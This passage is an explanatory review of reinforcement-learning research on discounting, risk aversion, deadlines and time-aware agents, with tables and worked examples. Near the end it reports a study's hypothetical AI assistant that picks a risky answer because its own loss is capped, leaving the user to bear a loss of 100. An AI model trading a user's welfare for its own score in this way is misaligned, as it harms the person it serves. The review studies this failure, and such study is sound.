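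### What the offline experiments found

Hu and colleagues first tested their ideas on 100 randomly generated environments, each with a 30-by-30 grid of states and ten actions per state. They hid half of the state-action pairs and measured how far the learned values were from the true ones at γ = 0.95. Learning with a lower γ reduced the error, and the best γ fell further as they made the agent's information about the available data less accurate.

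They then used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots, where scores run roughly from 0 to 100. Each training set had 50 recordings of moderately good behaviour plus up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table compares γ = 0.99 with a lower value (0.95 for TD3+BC and 0.9 for BCQ). Both algorithms already keep the agent close to the actions in the data.

| Robot and algorithm | Random fragments added | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at lower γ |
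|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, TD3+BC | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker, TD3+BC | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 0 | 52.8 | 40.3 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 100 | 1.0 | 41.6 |
| Half-cheetah, TD3+BC | 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Half-cheetah, TD3+BC | 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

On the walker and the hopper, the lower γ lowered scores by 10 to 12 points when the data were clean but prevented a collapse when they were noisy. It made little difference on the half-cheetah.

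A lower γ also helped soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that Hu and colleagues ran without the usual offline safeguards. The score rose from 0.6 to 28.1 on one half-cheetah dataset, from 48.7 to 65.1 on another, and from 3.6 to 97.1 on a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen. The pen result is weaker evidence for the effect of γ, because the agent there used an ensemble of 50 value networks, and Hu and colleagues list ensembles among the conservative methods. They also acknowledge that lowering γ works less well than the best offline algorithms of the time, since it affects every state and action alike.

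Pessimism may not have caused these gains. If every target overstates the true value by the same amount, bootstrapping can compound the error to 100 times that amount at γ = 0.99 but only 20 times at γ = 0.95. Lowering γ would therefore reduce the accumulated error even for someone who doesn't care about worst cases. Hu and colleagues describe a related effect, which they call *regularization*, and derive a bound on the agent's loss with two parts. One comes from limited data and grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so it is 25 times smaller at 0.95 than at 0.99. The other comes from optimising for the wrong γ and grows as γ moves away from the value used to evaluate the agent. According to this bound, the best γ should rise with the amount of data, and it did in their experiments.

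Later work has cast doubt on whether offline agents need deliberate pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) trains 100 models of the environment on the data and has the agent maximise its average return over them, not its return under the worst. The agent remembers earlier events in the episode, so it can work out which model fits as it goes. On 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, the agent's average score was 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method.

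Ni and colleagues also tried adding pessimism back by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the models disagreed. Small penalties left the average score at about 80, and the two largest reduced it to 73.1 and 57.4. But results varied widely between datasets. On one hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, and on a set of maze tasks, the unpenalised agent averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best competing model-based method. Pessimism still seems to help when the data cover only a narrow range of behaviour. Because these experiments varied a penalty and not γ, they provide only indirect evidence about Hu and colleagues' argument.

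The unpenalised agent worked because it planned far ahead, often for 64 to 512 steps, before relying on a bootstrapped value. When Ni and colleagues forced it to stop sooner, it overestimated values badly and its scores often fell to nearly zero. This supports the view that much of the difficulty in offline learning comes from errors that spread through bootstrapping. A lower γ also dampens these errors.

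### Shortening the horizon after a violation

An engineer who wants caution can make the discount depend on what the agent does. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take this approach. At each step, the environment reports how far the agent has exceeded certain limits, such as a maximum force on a joint. The method converts these violations into a continuation probability

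α = exp(−λ × sum of the violations)

where λ sets the strictness. It then multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by α. An agent within all its limits has α = 1 and learns as usual. A violation costs it part of the present reward and the same share of everything that follows. The simulation itself carries on, so the agent can still learn from what happens next.

Milosevic and colleagues trained simulated human figures to walk in their main experiment. The reward is 1 minus a measure of muscle effort, so without limits the best policy is to do nothing and collect 1 per step, for a total of 100 at γ = 0.99. But the speed limits include a minimum, and standing still counts as a violation of 1, which makes α about 0.82 at their λ of 0.2. Doing nothing is then worth only 4.3, even if it breaks no other limit. A figure that walks within all the limits and earns 0.8 per step collects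 80.

This design, too, requires non-negative rewards. If each step gave a reward of −1, the return would be −100 for obeying the limits forever and −4.3 for breaking them at α = 0.82, so the agent would seek out violations to shorten its horizon. Milosevic and colleagues assume non-negative rewards in their theory, and on tasks with mixed signs they add a positive constant to the reward during training. They prove that adding a constant is equivalent to rewarding the agent for survival, meaning the probability that the process reaches a randomly timed end before a violation stops it. The walking task's reward already includes such a constant, 1.

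They compared the method with Effort Weight Adaptation, an earlier technique that adjusts the effort penalty during training. The score measures how closely the figure's gait matches recordings of human walking, and neither method trains on it directly.

| Figure | Best score, stochastic horizons | Best score, earlier method | Training steps to best score (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9 | 75.8 | 4 against 20 |
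| 22 muscles | 70.1 | 69.3 | 31 against 41 |
| 90 muscles | 62.9 | 64.6 | 21 against 90 |

The walks were about equally realistic, and average violations fell to nearly zero early in training. The new method reached its best score sooner and with less fluctuation, but each result comes from only three training runs. Milosevic and colleagues also warn against treating the step counts as a measure of learning speed. The method needed careful setup, including an extensive search for suitable limits on each figure.

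The results were more mixed on Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that limits the agent's total violations. Across eight tasks, the new methods greatly reduced violations compared with an unconstrained agent while keeping competitive rewards. But the survival probability doesn't determine the total. Milosevic and colleagues construct a small example in which the probability stays fixed while the total grows without bound. In the benchmark's CarButton task, a version with fixed λ either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward. The method lowers the value of a violation but doesn't forbid it, so an agent will still commit one if the reward is large enough.

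## What happens when the objective contains both discounting and risk aversion?

An engineer who wants a cautious agent can train it on a risk-averse score, such as entropic risk, instead of the average return. The score is usually still computed on discounted rewards, and discounting shrinks the differences between a late gamble's possible outcomes. The agent is therefore less averse to a gamble whose rewards arrive later, and its best choice depends on the discount function and the risk score together.

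### Six targets on a grid

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that starts in the corner of a grid and can only move up or right. Six targets lie along the diagonal, and reaching one ends the episode. The agent can choose which target to head for but can't postpone a payoff. Target 4 pays a fixed amount, while each of the others pays one of two amounts with equal probability.

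| Target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 40 or 0 | 70 or 0 | 40 or 10 | 20 | 70 or 20 | 40 or 30 |
| Step at which it arrives | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Weight with γ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Hyperbolic weight, 1/(1 + t) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The hyperbolic weights have the form that an unknown hazard rate produces. Moghimi and colleagues combine each discount function with risk neutrality and with entropic risk at β = 0.5 and β = 1.5. The values below are for committing to each target at the start.

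| Attitude | Discounting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | γ = 0.8 | 16.00 | 17.92 | 8.19 | 4.19 | 6.04 | 3.01 | 2 |
| Neutral | hyperbolic | 10.00 | 8.75 | 4.17 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 2.92 | 1 |
| β = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4.65 | 4.19 | 4.00 | 2.96 | 3 |
| β = 0.5 | hyperbolic | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.90 | 2.50 | 3.23 | 2.87 | 5 |
| β = 1.5 | γ = 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 3.74 | 4.19 | 3.15 | 2.88 | 4 |
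| β = 1.5 | hyperbolic | 0.46 | 0.46 | 2.13 | 2.50 | 2.46 | 2.79 | 6 |

All six best targets differ. For example, in the cell for target 3 with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the discount weight is 0.8⁵ = 0.328, so the payoffs of 40 and 10 become 13.11 and 3.28. Multiplying these by −0.5 and taking exponentials gives 0.0014 and 0.1943, which average 0.0979. The logarithm of that average is −2.324, and dividing by −0.5 gives 4.65. The plain average of the discounted payoffs is 8.19, so risk aversion removes more than 40% of the target's discounted value.

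A risk-averse agent gives targets 1 and 2 the same score, although one has a possible reward of 70 and the other 40. This is because each target has a 50% chance of giving no reward, and that outcome dominates the average of the exponentials. However large the possible reward, the score can't exceed ln 2/β, which is 1.39 for β = 0.5.

Hyperbolic discounting moves the risk-neutral agent to an earlier target and both risk-averse agents to later ones because it changes how much weight a reward keeps over the extra steps between two targets. With γ = 0.8, a reward keeps 64% of its weight over any two steps. With hyperbolic discounting, it keeps only 50% from step 1 to step 3, but 83% from step 9 to step 11.

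The risk-neutral agent is choosing between targets 1 and 2. Target 2 pays 1.75 times as much on average, so it is worth two more steps if at least 57% of the weight remains, which is true with γ = 0.8 but not with the hyperbolic weights. The risk-averse agents rule out both targets because they may pay nothing, so they choose among later targets, where hyperbolic discounting is gentler. The agent with β = 1.5 is choosing between the sure 20 at target 4 and the 40 or 30 at target 6. Over the four steps between them, 41% of the weight remains with γ = 0.8 and 67% with hyperbolic weights. At 67%, the worst payoff at target 6 is exactly as good as the sure 20, so the chance of 40 makes target 6 the better choice.

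Moghimi and colleagues describe the agents' choices as progressively less risky as risk aversion increases. With hyperbolic discounting, this is true only of the discounted payoffs. The risk-neutral agent picks target 1, whose payoffs are 40 apart, while the agent with β = 0.5 picks target 5, whose payoffs are 50 apart. Discounting reduces these gaps to 20 and 5, respectively.

### Why aversion fades with delay

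For entropic risk, the effect of delay has a simple formula. If a random payoff X arrives at step t, its score is

−(1/β) · ln E[exp(−β·γ^t·X)] = γ^t × (entropic risk of X with coefficient β·γ^t)

Delay therefore multiplies the value by γ^t, as for any agent, and also reduces the risk-aversion coefficient from β to β·γ^t. With another discount function, the weight at step t replaces γ^t.

Suppose an agent with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 faces a coin toss that pays 20 or nothing. The table gives the sure payment, on the same date, that the agent values as much as the toss. For a risk-neutral agent, this payment would always be 10.

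| Steps until payment | Effective coefficient | Equivalent sure payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 5.66 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 8.21 |
| 300 | 0.0049 | 9.75 |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 9.97 |

This agent chooses a guaranteed reward of 8 over the coin toss if both rewards would arrive immediately, but chooses the coin toss if both would arrive in 100 steps. An engineer who measured the agent's caution on immediate gambles would overestimate how cautious it is about delayed ones.

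The same fading weakens protection against late disasters. If the 1% chance of losing 100 in Thoppe and colleagues' example came 22 steps later, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the average outcome would shrink from −1 to −0.10 and the entropic risk from −54 to −0.17. The delay reduces the average about tenfold but the entropic risk more than 300-fold, so the rare disaster loses almost all the extra weight that a risk-averse objective is meant to add.

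### A cautious phase, then a neutral one

Entropic risk is one case of a wider result. Moghimi and colleagues prove that risk aversion fades with time for any smooth, strictly increasing utility function of the total return, provided that rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. At step t, the rewards already collected are fixed, and future rewards can change the total only within a range proportional to D_t, the sum of the remaining weights. This range shrinks with time, and a smooth utility function is nearly linear over a short enough range. Maximising the average of an increasing linear function of the return is the same as maximising the average return, so the agent's ranking of actions approaches the risk-neutral one.

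A planner can therefore follow a risk-averse policy up to some step T and then switch to a risk-neutral policy with ordinary exponential discounting. For entropic risk, Moghimi and colleagues show that switching costs at most

β · Δ² · D_T² / 8

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible reward. With β = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, the highest possible return is 100. The bound is 125 for a switch at the start, which guarantees nothing, but it falls to 2.2 at step 200 and 0.3 at step 300. Ordinary hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so Moghimi and colleagues replace their tail with an exponential one. They offer the scheme as a tool for analysis, not as a practical algorithm.

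After the switch, the policy is *stationary*, meaning it depends on the state and not on the time. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) similarly concludes that, for entropic risk, the best policy generally changes over time but may eventually become stationary.

The result doesn't extend to *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. An agent maximising CVaR has no reason to seek more reward once it has collected enough to secure its worst cases, so it becomes indifferent between safe options rather than risk-neutral. On the grid with hyperbolic weights, targets 4 and 6 both have a CVaR of 2.5 over the worst 10% of outcomes, because this measure doesn't count the chance of 40 at target 6.

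### Preference reversal and time consistency

Fedus and colleagues give the example of a risk-free choice between $1 at step t and $1.10 one step later. With exponential discounting, the later payment is worth 1.1 × γ times the earlier one, so at every t the agent waits if γ is above 0.909 and takes the dollar if γ is below it. With hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t), the ratio is 1.1 × (1 + t)/(2 + t). This is 0.55 at t = 0, so the agent takes the dollar. The ratio reaches 1 at t = 9, and for any larger t the agent plans to wait. This switch as both dates move further into the future is called a *preference reversal*.

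Suppose the agent plans to wait at step 20. When it reaches that step, it waits if it still measures delay from the start of the episode. If it measures delay from the present instead, the dollar is immediate, so the agent takes it and abandons its plan. An agent is *time-consistent* if the plan that was best at the start remains best at every later step.

A policy that ignores elapsed time can't carry out the original plan. It must respond the same way to identical-looking offers at steps 0 and 20, but the plan requires different responses. Fedus and colleagues' hyperbolic agent has this limitation because it combines its values for different discount factors with the same weights at every step. Moghimi and colleagues correct this by multiplying the weight for each discount factor γ by γ^t, where t is the number of elapsed steps, and then rescaling the weights, so higher discount factors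 count for more as the episode goes on.

Risk aversion can break time consistency even without discounting. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which the agent maximizes CVaR, here the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. A move pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice, where the agent can take 0 or gamble on a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2. At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are those that reach the second choice. Their average is 0 if the agent takes the sure option and 0.7 if it gambles, so it plans to gamble. If it reaches that choice and recalculates, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes consists of the −2 alone, so it takes the 0.

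Gagne and Dayan compare two remedies. A *precommitted* agent keeps judging outcomes from the start, which here makes it risk-neutral at the second choice. In general, such an agent needs to know what it has already collected, so Moghimi and colleagues add elapsed time and a running total of rewards, the *stock*, to its input. A *nested* agent applies the risk score at every step to the scores from the next step. It never needs to revise a plan, but applying the score repeatedly makes it more cautious. In a variant of the example, it accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a possible loss of 5 that has only a one-in-a-thousand chance, even after the agent has reached the second choice.

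Both remedies, precommitment and nesting, exist for discounted entropic risk. Under precommitment, the risk coefficient at step t is β·γ^t, and Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023) use these time-dependent risk levels to compute policies step by step in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*. Thoppe and colleagues' permanent-loss example uses the nested version. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that nesting guarantees an optimal stationary policy, whereas applying the risk measure once to the whole return may not give time-consistent policies.

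The drawback of the nested method is that the value the agent assigns to a gamble depends on when it learns the result. For the coin toss between 20 and nothing, paid at step 100 with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the nested agent assigns a value of 3.00 if the coin lands at the first step and 2.07 if it lands just before payment. The precommitted agent assigns 3.00 in both cases. Without discounting, the two methods agree, and *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that one policy can then be optimal for both the whole problem and every later part of it.

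### Savings goals and Atari games

Moghimi and colleagues trained agents on a savings problem. An agent starts with wealth of 100 and chooses one of 15 investment portfolios each period. Halfway through, it can buy a goal that costs 100 and is worth 1,000 points. At the end, it can buy one that costs 150 and is worth 2,000. These are the results for 30 periods, averaged over three training runs.

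| Objective | Discounting | Bought early goal | Bought late goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Average | γ = 0.99 | 27.5% | 69.8% |
| Average | hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 43.8% | 58.7% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | none | 88.9% | 6.2% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 84.2% | 8.7% |

Hyperbolic discounting made the risk-neutral agent buy the early goal more often. It had no clear effect on the risk-averse agent, whose rates of buying that goal have standard errors of 6 to 8 points. Risk aversion had already pushed that agent towards the early goal, which it could usually afford at once. On the grid, risk aversion favoured later targets because the near ones might yield nothing. Whether risk aversion favours earlier or later outcomes therefore depends on when the safer payoffs are available.

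The experiment doesn't establish that the risk-neutral results show a preference reversal that exponential discounting can't capture, although Moghimi and colleagues interpret them that way. Rewards come at only two dates, periods 15 and 30. The hyperbolic weights give the later date 70% of the earlier one's weight, compared with 86% for γ = 0.99. A fixed γ of about 0.976 would also give 70%, and therefore the same best policy. The experiment could reveal a reversal only if the same agent faced the trade-off at more than one distance in time.

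The Atari experiments test time consistency only in risk-neutral agents. Each agent had three training runs of 40 million frames on each of 50 games. The table compares the time-consistent hyperbolic agent with four others.

| Compared with | Sees elapsed time | Games won, of 50 | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, constant weights | no | 39 | 18.1% |
| Hyperbolic, constant weights | yes | 33 | 8.0% |
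| Single γ = 0.99 | no | 40 | 51.3% |
| Ten discount factors, acting on the largest | no | 36 | 17.0% |

Adding the time to the constant-weight agent's inputs reduced the median gap from 18.1% to 8.0%, so much of the advantage may come from that information. Moghimi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the time-consistent objective. Greater patience could also explain it, because the time-consistent agent's weights move towards its largest discount factor as a game goes on. An agent that received the time and always acted on the largest discount factor would help separate these two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

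### What a single fixed γ assumes

Pitis derives discounting from seven axioms about an agent's preferences. Four come from standard expected utility theory. They require a consistent ranking of options, rule out infinitely good or bad ones, and include the independence rule for mixed options. The other three concern planning:

- Policies that lead to identical behaviour are equally good.
- Choosing an action doesn't change how the agent ranks its plans for afterwards (*dynamic consistency*).
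- Following a policy for more and more steps brings the utility ever closer to that of following it forever.

Pitis also assumes that preferences don't depend on elapsed time or on past events, unless the state records them. Together, these conditions give

utility now = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected utility of the next state

where R and Γ can depend on the current state s and action a. The factor Γ acts as the discount factor. It can even exceed 1 in places, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering. A single γ requires the further assumption that one step of delay has the same effect in every state and after every action, and the axioms don't imply this.

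The equation uses the plain average of the next state's utility, so an agent with a fixed γ whose utility is its discounted return must be risk-neutral about that return. Discounted entropic risk, computed once from the start, fits the axioms only if the state includes the time t, because its aversion coefficient changes over time. Its utility is then −exp(−β × remaining discounted rewards), which satisfies the equation with R = 0 and Γ = exp(−β·γ^t·r), where r is the reward for the current action. This effective discount factor depends on the reward and approaches 1 as the aversion coefficient shrinks. The nested version doesn't fit the axioms, because its current utility is a nonlinear function of the next state's expected utility.

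Training with a fixed γ can still yield the correct optimal policy. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs a reward function that gives the optimal policy the same value as its true utility. However, this reward function may rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, so an agent that increases its discounted return without reaching the optimum could become worse by the original preferences.

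## How does a deadline change the risks an agent takes?

With a fixed discount factor and no deadline, an agent has no reason to act differently in the same state at different times. But if the task truly ends after a set number of steps, the agent receives no rewards or penalties after that point, so the best action in a given state can change as time runs out, even for a risk-neutral agent.

Whether a deadline makes an agent look cautious or bold depends on which option can deliver its reward in time. On the cart's track, a 50-step deadline leaves enough time for the sure prize but not for the gamble, so the agent looks cautious. In the next example, the risky action is faster, so the agent looks bold.

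### Waiting or overtaking

Pardo and colleagues built a small task called Queue of Cars. The agent drives a car behind a slow queue, with an exit nine slots ahead. At each step it can wait, which has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot, or overtake, which has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a crash that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

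Without discounting, the value of a position is the chance of reaching the exit before the deadline. We can calculate it by working backwards from the last step. For a car one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting succeeds with probability 0.5.

With two steps left, a car that waits gets out immediately half the time and otherwise still has a 0.8 chance of getting out on the last step, so waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking is worth 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, because the car gets a second chance only after the 10% of attempts that neither succeed nor end in a crash. The values in the table are for an agent that chooses the best action at every later step.

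| Steps left, one slot from the exit | Wait now | Overtake now | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | overtake |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.880 | wait |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.890 | wait |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.895 | wait |

An agent that crashes loses any chance of getting out later. On the last step, it has no later chance to lose, so crashing is no worse than failing to move.

Further from the exit, the agent has to start overtaking earlier. Repeating the calculation for the other slots gives these rules:

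| Slots to the exit | Overtake with | Wait with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step left | 2 or more |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 4 or more |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 8 or more |
| 9 | 9 to 12 | 13 or more |

When fewer steps remain than slots to the exit, neither action can get the car there. An agent that starts nine slots from the exit with 12 steps should overtake at once, but its chance of success is only 40%.

### The same boldness without a deadline

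Suppose the deadline is gone and the agent discounts instead. One slot from the exit, the value W of waiting for as long as it takes satisfies W = 0.5 + 0.5γW, so

W = 0.5 / (1 − 0.5γ)

Similarly, overtaking until the car either exits or crashes is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.1γ). Overtaking and waiting are worth the same at γ = 6/7, or about 0.857. Overtaking is better below that value, and waiting is better above it. At γ = 0.8, overtaking is worth 0.870 and waiting is worth 0.833. At γ = 0.99, overtaking is worth 0.888 and waiting is worth 0.990.

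Deadlines and discounting both favor overtaking by reducing the value of still being in the queue at the next step. Compared with waiting, overtaking raises the chance of getting out now by 0.3 and lowers the chance of still being in the queue by 0.4, so waiting is better only if a place in the queue at the next step is worth more than 0.75 now. That place is worth nothing on the last step, and less than 0.75 at any γ below 6/7.

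An observer who sees a car overtake one slot from the exit can't tell whether discounting or a deadline is responsible without also seeing its choices in other slots. The threshold of 6/7 is the same in every slot, so an agent with discounting alone always overtakes or always waits, while a deadline makes it switch between the two.

The two effects also add up. With two steps left, waiting is better only if 0.8γ exceeds 0.75, so γ must be above 0.9375. An agent with γ = 0.9 would overtake at that point, but it would wait if there were no deadline.

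A random deadline can make an agent take risks throughout an episode. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, restate the equivalence between discounting and a constant chance of stopping. By that equivalence, if the queue task had more than a 1/7 chance of being cut off after each step, overtaking would always be best. The agent would have no added reason to hurry as the episode went on, because its expected time left would be the same at every step.

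### Agents with and without a clock

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the queue task with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. One version, called *time-aware*, received the number of steps left as part of its input and learned to choose the best action for its distance and remaining time.

The standard version observed only its position, so it could learn only a fixed probability of overtaking in each slot. These probabilities were suboptimal and varied with the random seed, the number that initializes the random choices in training. Two agents with the same objective, algorithm and task could therefore appear to have different attitudes to risk.

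Such an agent might mix its actions because it cannot tell when waiting is better and when overtaking is better. Suppose it always starts one slot from the exit with three steps left. Without a clock, it succeeds with probability 0.875 if it always waits and 0.888 if it always overtakes. Its best strategy is to overtake at random about half the time, which succeeds with probability 0.904. With a clock, it would wait twice and then overtake if necessary, which succeeds with probability 0.950.

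The underlying problem is *state aliasing*, in which situations that differ in a relevant way look identical to the agent. When the agent is two slots from the exit, its best possible chance of success is 0.92 with five steps left and zero with one. An agent without a clock has a single estimate for both situations, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 0.46 in one of them.

Aliasing also disrupts learning. When time runs out, the learning target is the reward alone, but at any earlier step the target for the same state also includes the value of the next state. The estimate settles between these two targets, at a point that depends on the agent's own behaviour. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps sees the episode end there on one visit in T, while an agent that always leaves at once never does. The state's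 apparent chance of ending the episode therefore changes as the policy changes.

*Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) finds the same problem in agents that set their own short deadlines. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal every few steps, and a low-level policy pursues it until the next choice. Liu and Jing learn a separate value for each number of steps left before that choice. Over five pairs of training runs, their agent succeeded an average of 32.8% of the time on a task in which a simulated ant has to move an object and cross a gap, compared with 9.6% for an earlier method, HIRO. Every variant in their ablations kept the remaining-time values, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from them.

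Other recent work gives more direct evidence that agents take the remaining time into account. In *R2L*, an agent learns to maximise its chance of getting through a network with random delays within a time budget. At one junction, it takes a shorter but potentially riskier road when fewer than about 17 units of time remain, but prioritises reliability when it has more time.

*TGPO* (2025) trains agents on control tasks in which events must happen within set periods. Removing the inputs that record which parts of the task are complete cut the success rate by 41.48%, and removing the time counter as well brought it down to 11.43%. The second figure reflects the loss of both, so it probably overstates the counter's own contribution.

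### Costs that fall after the deadline

In the queue task, hurrying risks a crash within the episode. An agent can also gain from an action whose penalties come mostly after the episode ends. Pardo and colleagues isolate this effect in their Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, where it receives a penalty of 1 per step.

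Without discounting, jumping with n steps left gives a return of 2 − n. The best policy is therefore to stay until the final step and then jump, which gives a return of 1. In episodes of three or more steps, an agent without a clock can do no better than staying in A throughout, which gives a return of zero. In a two-step episode, it can get an average return of 0.25 by tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to jump.

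Heavy discounting can have the same effect as the deadline, as it did with the permanent loss in Thoppe and colleagues' example. With no time limit, an agent with γ below 0.5 jumps into the trap immediately.

A more striking example comes from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. Pardo and colleagues trained it on episodes of 300 steps. The time-aware agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the limit. This gained it some extra distance, and the episode ended before a fall could reduce its reward.

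The dive is the correct policy if the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, but it would be a serious fault in a robot that had to keep going. For that robot, the time limit is only a convenience in training, and the remedy is to use partial-episode bootstrapping rather than give the agent a clock.

The agent without a clock didn't learn to dive, and its training became very unstable when the discount factor was large. With γ = 1, it learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. Moving would have earned more reward, but the agent failed to learn how, so its apparent caution didn't come from the objective.

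### What the clock adds on standard tasks

Pardo and colleagues also compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 standard simulated-robot control tasks, most with 1,000-step episodes. They trained each agent ten times.

At γ = 0.99, the agents with and without a clock often improved together at first. On tasks such as walking, the agent without a clock later levelled off while the other kept improving. Pardo and colleagues attribute this to the agents' growing skill. Beginners rarely reach the time limit because they fall early. As they learn to walk well, they reach it often, and states that look the same without a clock then lead to different returns.

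At γ = 1, the gap was wider, and the agent without a clock often failed drastically. A robot that earns 1 per step and never falls shows why. Without discounting, its true value declines from 1,000 at the first step to 1 at the last, so no single estimate is close for most of the episode. At γ = 0.99, its value starts near 100 and stays above 95 until about 300 steps remain, so an estimate of 100 is nearly right for 70% of the episode.

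Pardo and colleagues saw this difference in the values agents learned on a task that required keeping a pendulum upright. The time-aware agent's estimate fell along a curve with discounting and along a straight line without it. The agent without time awareness learned a single constant value.

Discounting can therefore partly make up for the lack of a clock, which may be one reason γ = 0.99 sometimes works better than γ = 1 even when the goal is undiscounted. Pardo and colleagues give other reasons why agents without clocks often do well. The time limit may be so long that they seldom reach it, or the observations may reveal the time indirectly, as the distance travelled does for a runner. Memory of earlier observations can also help. If the limit never changes, an agent that counts its steps has the same information as one that knows how many are left.

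### Deadlines and limited losses

A deadline can make an agent take even more risk if it also has little left to lose. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the process stops, and the agent doesn't bear the rest of the loss.

In one example, an agent with a budget of 1 chooses each round between a safe coin that always pays 1 and a risky coin that is equally likely to win or lose 10. The risky coin has an average payoff of zero, but an agent with a budget of 1 can lose only that 1. With three rounds, starting with the risky coin gives an expected final budget of 6.875, and starting with the safe one gives 6.5. With ten rounds, ten safe tosses guarantee a final budget of 11, while starting with the risky coin gives an expected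 10 at most. Losing the whole budget early does more harm in a longer game because the agent forfeits more rounds.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove a more general result for agents that maximise expected reward. When the budget is small, a short horizon favours risky actions and a long horizon favours survival. With a large enough budget, the agent takes the action with the highest average payoff.

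Their example of an AI assistant shows how this can harm someone else. The assistant earns points for satisfying a user, who leaves if the total falls to zero. A moderate answer gives +10 with 90% probability and −20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed one gives +10 with 95% probability and −100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. If the assistant has 10 points and one answer left, it can lose at most 10 from either failure, so it values the moderate answer at 8 and the detailed one at 9. It chooses the detailed answer, although the user may suffer the full loss of 100.

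Increasing the penalty for the worst outcome wouldn't change this choice, since the assistant never pays more than its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest either rewarding safer alternatives or training with a longer horizon. Rewarding safer alternatives works reliably only if some available action never leads to the bad outcome.

They also tested five language models on the coin game. Three reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the risky coin first in the three-round game and the safe one first in the ten-round game. Two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the safe coin in both. The reasoning models also chose the safe coin in both games when prompted to think as little as possible.

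The safe choice in the short game seems to reflect a calculation mistake rather than risk aversion. In their printed answers, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash counted the full loss of 10, although the game would have stopped at zero. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the test as qualitative, and it provides little evidence of how often current models would make either choice.

### Language models against the clock

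Near a deadline, turning down a decent offer is a gamble. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate a job contract within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The agents learned the time limit only at the start in one condition, while in the other each message also showed the seconds remaining.

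Agents using GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version of GPT-5.1 then used in ChatGPT, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations without the countdown and 97 of 300 with it. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the agents with the countdown accepted them far more often. When the limit was a number of turns instead, the same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time. Someone who saw only the failed negotiations might conclude that the agents took risks by holding out for too much.

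Lack of information about the time is only part of the explanation, however. A repeated reminder to act urgently, with no numbers in it, produced more deals than the countdown. Telling the agents to work out the remaining time themselves raised the deal rate of GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7%, but GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 16.3% to 14.3%.

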